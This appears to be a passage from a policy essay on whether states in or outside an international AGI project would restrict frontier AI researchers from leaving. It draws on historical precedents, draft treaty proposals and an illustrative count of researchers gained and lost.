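A government might also restrict its researchers to gain bargaining power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a project led by the United States and eight other founding members. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. One way the note lists for other countries to push the United States into sharing control is to threaten to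 ban their citizens from working on US-based AI projects. Because such a ban would apply to employment, a government could enforce it with fines or the loss of a professional licence, without restricting travel. It would also be easy to lift once the United States agreed to share control, unlike a measure meant to protect secrets.

China's reported approval list is the closest current precedent for a state outside a joint project that wants to keep its researchers. An older one is that of Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist who had worked in Cambridge since 1921. When he visited home in 1934, the Soviet government refused to let him return to Cambridge. It then bought the equipment from his laboratory there and built him an institute in Moscow. Like the founders of Manus, Kapitsa was living abroad, and his government could keep him only because he had visited home.

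### A member whose laboratories have closed

A member state that has shut its own laboratories has given up a profitable industry to stop others from racing ahead, but a few hundred of its residents could now help a non-member do so. If they did, the other members would probably blame that state.

In late 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian officials at a Moscow airport stopped several dozen missile specialists, some with their families, from leaving for North Korea. The specialists' design bureau had lost most of its work. This is probably the closest precedent for an exit control that serves other countries' security, although Russia also wanted Western aid at the time and had little to gain from a better-armed North Korea.

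Governments mostly dealt with unemployed weapons scientists by giving them work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Science and Technology Center, which started in 1994 and kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. In 1995 South Africa rehired Wouter Basson, the former head of its secret chemical and biological weapons programme, partly because American and British officials worried about his trips to Libya.

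Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would halt the most dangerous AI development instead of moving it into a joint project, but it would put the same kinds of people out of work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, probably only hundreds of them critical to frontier AI. They quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

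So few people are involved that paying them to stay out of the field is affordable. At an illustrative average of $1 million a year each, paying 5,000 people would cost $5 billion a year, and paying only the most important 150 would cost $150 million. By comparison, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a European public AI laboratory at €30–35 billion over its first three years. But a million dollars wouldn't satisfy everyone. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) notes that Google DeepMind has offered top researchers millions in equity to change employers, and a rich non-member could match that. Some people would refuse any sum because they wanted to keep building frontier models.

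Exit controls would therefore matter mainly for the few researchers who refused both a job in the project and money to stop their research. In a country with independent courts, the government would have to persuade a judge that it was necessary to keep someone who had broken no law from leaving. It might find it easier to make certain work for states outside the project a crime, then prosecute anyone who came home after doing it. That would deter people with family or property in the country, but not those prepared to leave for good.

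### A non-member that offers them jobs

A non-member state with chips but few experts would have much to gain from the closures. It could offer researchers visas, high salaries and a laboratory where frontier work was still legal. The members would have abolished these researchers' jobs, so the non-member wouldn't need to persuade them to leave good positions.

The United States has recruited foreign experts several times. Scher and colleagues describe how it hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War under the secret Project Overcast, later known as Paperclip. A related British and American mission captured German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. A 1949 law let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high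 technology. In these cases, recruiting experts also kept them away from a rival. A state outside a joint project could likewise defend hiring AI researchers by saying that otherwise someone worse would get them.

Controlling chips would be the members' best defence, since the experts could do little without them. The MAGIC proposal would restrict exports of AI chips to states that hadn't signed, and the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has a presumption against selling them to non-members. These restrictions would have little effect on a non-member that already had a large stock of chips or could make its own.

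Forethought relies on rewards for non-members "in good standing": a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, a country must not train models above a set amount of computation without permission, and must not attack members. The draft treaty doesn't mention hiring, so a non-member could employ the entire research staff of a closed laboratory and still collect its share of the profits, as long as their training runs stayed under the limit.

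### A member that lets people leave

Some members would refuse to confine anyone. Their constitutions might forbid it, or voters might see it as something only dictatorships do. A member with few frontier researchers might also expect larger members to deal with the problem.

West Germany was in this position in the early 1960s, when German engineers were building rockets for Egypt. Israel demanded that the West German government bring them home, while Israel's secret service threatened some of them and sent letter bombs. The West German government considered legislation but mainly offered the engineers good jobs in Germany. The offers worked, though slowly, and most of the engineers had left Egypt by the middle of the decade. The threats and letter bombs also gave them a reason to leave.

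One permissive member could weaken the controls of all the others. If France barred a researcher from travelling to non-members but let them visit a project laboratory in Canada, and Canada had no exit controls, the researcher could fly from there to a non-member. France could prevent this by restricting trips to other members too, but then its researchers would need permission to visit colleagues on the project. A shared list of restricted researchers, enforced at every member's border, would solve the problem only if the members without exit controls agreed to adopt them.

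The other members could also punish the permissive one. Petropoulos and colleagues would let a European project suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expel it. One ground for expulsion is unauthorised technology transfer, which clearly covers a government that hands over files, but members could dispute whether it covers one that lets an unemployed engineer leave the country. Expulsion would also add another country with expertise to those outside the project.

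### Confined researchers can keep working

The main objection to seeing exit controls as helpful to a joint project is that if a non-member confines its best researchers, they will carry on training models at home. Without the controls, some of them might have joined the project, which would have strengthened it and weakened its competitor. The controls may therefore preserve the programme that the joint project most wants to end.

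Kapitsa's later career supports this. After an angry period in which he did little research, he discovered in Moscow that liquid helium can flow without friction, work that later won him a Nobel Prize. The Soviet Union gained important research by keeping him, but confinement didn't make him do whatever the state wanted. He left the Soviet atomic bomb project within months, after a quarrel with its chief.

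Exit controls could also keep knowledge from spreading to more states. In *Open Doors, Tighter Controls*, an analysis for GRICI, a Japanese institute that studies China, Chien-Fu Chen stresses tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain through experience and never fully write down. Chen suggests that limiting people's movement could control knowledge that document checks would miss. If ten researchers would otherwise leave a non-member for four other countries, the joint project might prefer that they stay, so that it faces one competent rival instead of five.

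The strength of this reply depends on where the researchers would otherwise have gone. The controls hurt the project if most would have joined it, but probably help it if most would have gone to other non-members, at least where those countries have the chips to use what they learn from the researchers.

The number of such countries is likely to grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. After three years, the same model would need 27 times less computation. A country with far too few chips today might then have enough, and lack only people who knew the newer methods. But AI systems are taking over more of the research. If they could do most of it, a non-member with good models and enough chips would need few human experts, and confining researchers would achieve little.

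The objection is much weaker for a member state. Travel limits keep a non-member's programme staffed, but a member's frontier laboratories have closed, so researchers confined there would have no legal frontier work to do at home.

### Remote work, publication and foreign laboratories in China

That expert might still find work online. Hausenloy and colleagues think MAGIC wouldn't have to move its researchers to one site, because so much of their work can be done remotely. If they're right, an engineer in a member state could also work from home for a laboratory in a non-member state, and holding the engineer's passport wouldn't prevent it.

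Scher and colleagues try to close this gap. Their draft agreement would forbid members to assist banned research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. In their example, a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and each state would have to stop the activity on its own territory. This works if all three have signed. If the company and the chips are in countries that haven't signed, only the engineer's home state would have to act, and it would need to notice a job that may look like ordinary software work. An exit ban wouldn't help, because the engineer can do the job without leaving.

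Open publication further weakens the case for confinement. A researcher who can't leave Hangzhou can still share a new training method with every laboratory in the world by publishing a full account of it. DeepSeek was publishing its methods while it was reportedly holding passports, so its travel controls could at most protect what the papers left out. A state that wanted to stop knowledge from spreading would have to restrict papers as well, and might lose researchers who care about academic recognition.

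Foreign companies can also hire Chinese researchers without moving them abroad. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, and many people who trained there later took senior jobs at Chinese technology companies. An engineer who leaves Alibaba for a foreign company's Shanghai office brings their know-how and needs no travel approval. Chinese officials could use technology-export rules against such a move, and they can watch an office in Shanghai more easily than one in California. Chen also expects foreign firms to respond to China's new border rules by separating their Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the company and moving sensitive work elsewhere, which would limit this kind of hiring.

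Exit controls would obstruct a joint project more than they obstruct an ordinary foreign employer. A company can open a branch in the researchers' own country, but a joint project's designers want guarded buildings and isolated networks, so they would be unlikely to open one in a non-member state. The non-member's researchers would have to travel to join.

### Counting the people gained and lost

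Exit controls can also cause a state to lose researchers, because people who are abroad may decide not to come back. A small example with invented numbers shows how the gains and losses compare.

Suppose that without controls, 8 leading researchers leave a country each year and 20 return from abroad. With controls, only 1 leaves, but returns fall to 12 because some people don't want to risk being unable to travel again.

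| | Leave | Return | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Controls, returns fall to 12 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Controls, returns fall to 14 | 1 | 14 | 13 |

The effect of the controls is

departures prevented − returns lost = (8 − 1) − (20 − 12) = 7 − 8 = −1

The state has stopped almost everyone who wanted to leave and still ends up one researcher worse off each year. An official who looked only at departures would think the policy was a great success, because airport records don't show the people who never came back.

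The result depends on how many returning researchers the state loses. It breaks even if returns fall by 35%, to 13, and gains one researcher a year if they fall only to 14. The example assumed a 40% fall.

The sum also gives everyone equal weight. A government that chooses the names on its list carefully might think that each person it keeps is worth 1.5 of those who would have returned. The effect is then 7 × 1.5 − 8, a gain of 2.5. But someone returning from a leading American laboratory may bring methods that nobody in the country knows, so each returnee could just as easily be worth more than each person kept.

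The policy's net gain would shrink if young researchers left before they became important enough to be listed. Three extra departures of this kind a year would raise the total from 1 to 4 and reduce the net gain from 11 to 8.

Nobody has published the numbers needed to make this calculation for China. One case Chen describes suggests that a single ban can deter many people. In 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended all employee travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its managing directors, Chenyue Mao, from leaving. Mao returned to the United States after several months. However, a bank's travel policy is a poor guide to where scientists choose to live, since returning researchers have family and career reasons that a visiting banker doesn't.

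The same reasoning applies to a joint project, which would have to recruit from many countries. Forethought's note suggests that some leading American researchers would be more willing to work for an international project than for a purely national one, and more willing to accept its strict security. The project might lose that advantage if its host country could stop staff from going home. It would have to weigh the secrets such a rule protected against the good applicants it deterred.

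### What the proposals provide for staff

Designers of joint projects have written more about hiring researchers than about losing them. Under *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, the project would recruit talented researchers from around the world and require security clearances. Petropoulos and colleagues want a European project to be free of the rigid pay scales that make it hard for public bodies to compete for AI staff. Forethought proposes that the project pay one or more existing companies to develop AGI, so many researchers could presumably keep their current employer. Researchers at a company that didn't get the contract would be in a worse position, and the draft treaty has no clause about them.

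MAGIC has the strictest terms for its own employees. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, monitoring of scientists' private lives, and confidentiality agreements that scientists could be imprisoned for breaking. Scientists who left couldn't take up similar AI work. These terms resemble those for China's secrecy-bearing staff, who also face a cooling-off period, but the proposal doesn't include a travel approval requirement or an exit ban. Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how anyone would enforce the work ban against a scientist who had moved to a non-member state. They also don't address staff whose laboratories closed and who, because MAGIC didn't hire them, would never have signed its agreements.

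Proposals that follow the original CERN more closely have nearly the opposite aim. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* praises CERN because scientists come for a limited time and then take their experience back to their home institutions and companies. Petropoulos and colleagues also want this, but they would keep sensitive work with in-house teams and limit outside collaboration. Their project wouldn't have a monopoly, so private laboratories could stay open and there would be no mass unemployment among frontier researchers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage defined a "CERN for AI" broadly, as a civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies. He listed their incentives to take part among the details still to settle.

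Scher and colleagues propose the most extensive measures for researchers outside the official programme. Each member would have an agency that kept in touch with people working near the banned topics and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former frontier researchers, with the researcher's home state watching to prevent misconduct, and an international body could monitor where they worked. This monitoring is closer to travel reporting than to an exit ban, since officials would know about a new job but couldn't refuse it. The draft's articles on research and verification neither require nor forbid a member to stop anyone from leaving.

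The proposals give more protection to people who report wrongdoing. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that technical staff in a project run by the United States alone have a formal way to dissent anonymously through a representative. Scher and colleagues would have members offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. They also list "restriction of movement" among the forms of retaliation that members must prevent.

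That protection would be hard to combine with exit controls. A researcher who knew about a secret training run might need to go abroad to speak safely. A member that required approval for all its researchers' foreign trips could stop that researcher from leaving without singling anyone out. The other members would have trouble telling whether it was keeping secrets from non-members or hiding a banned project from fellow members.
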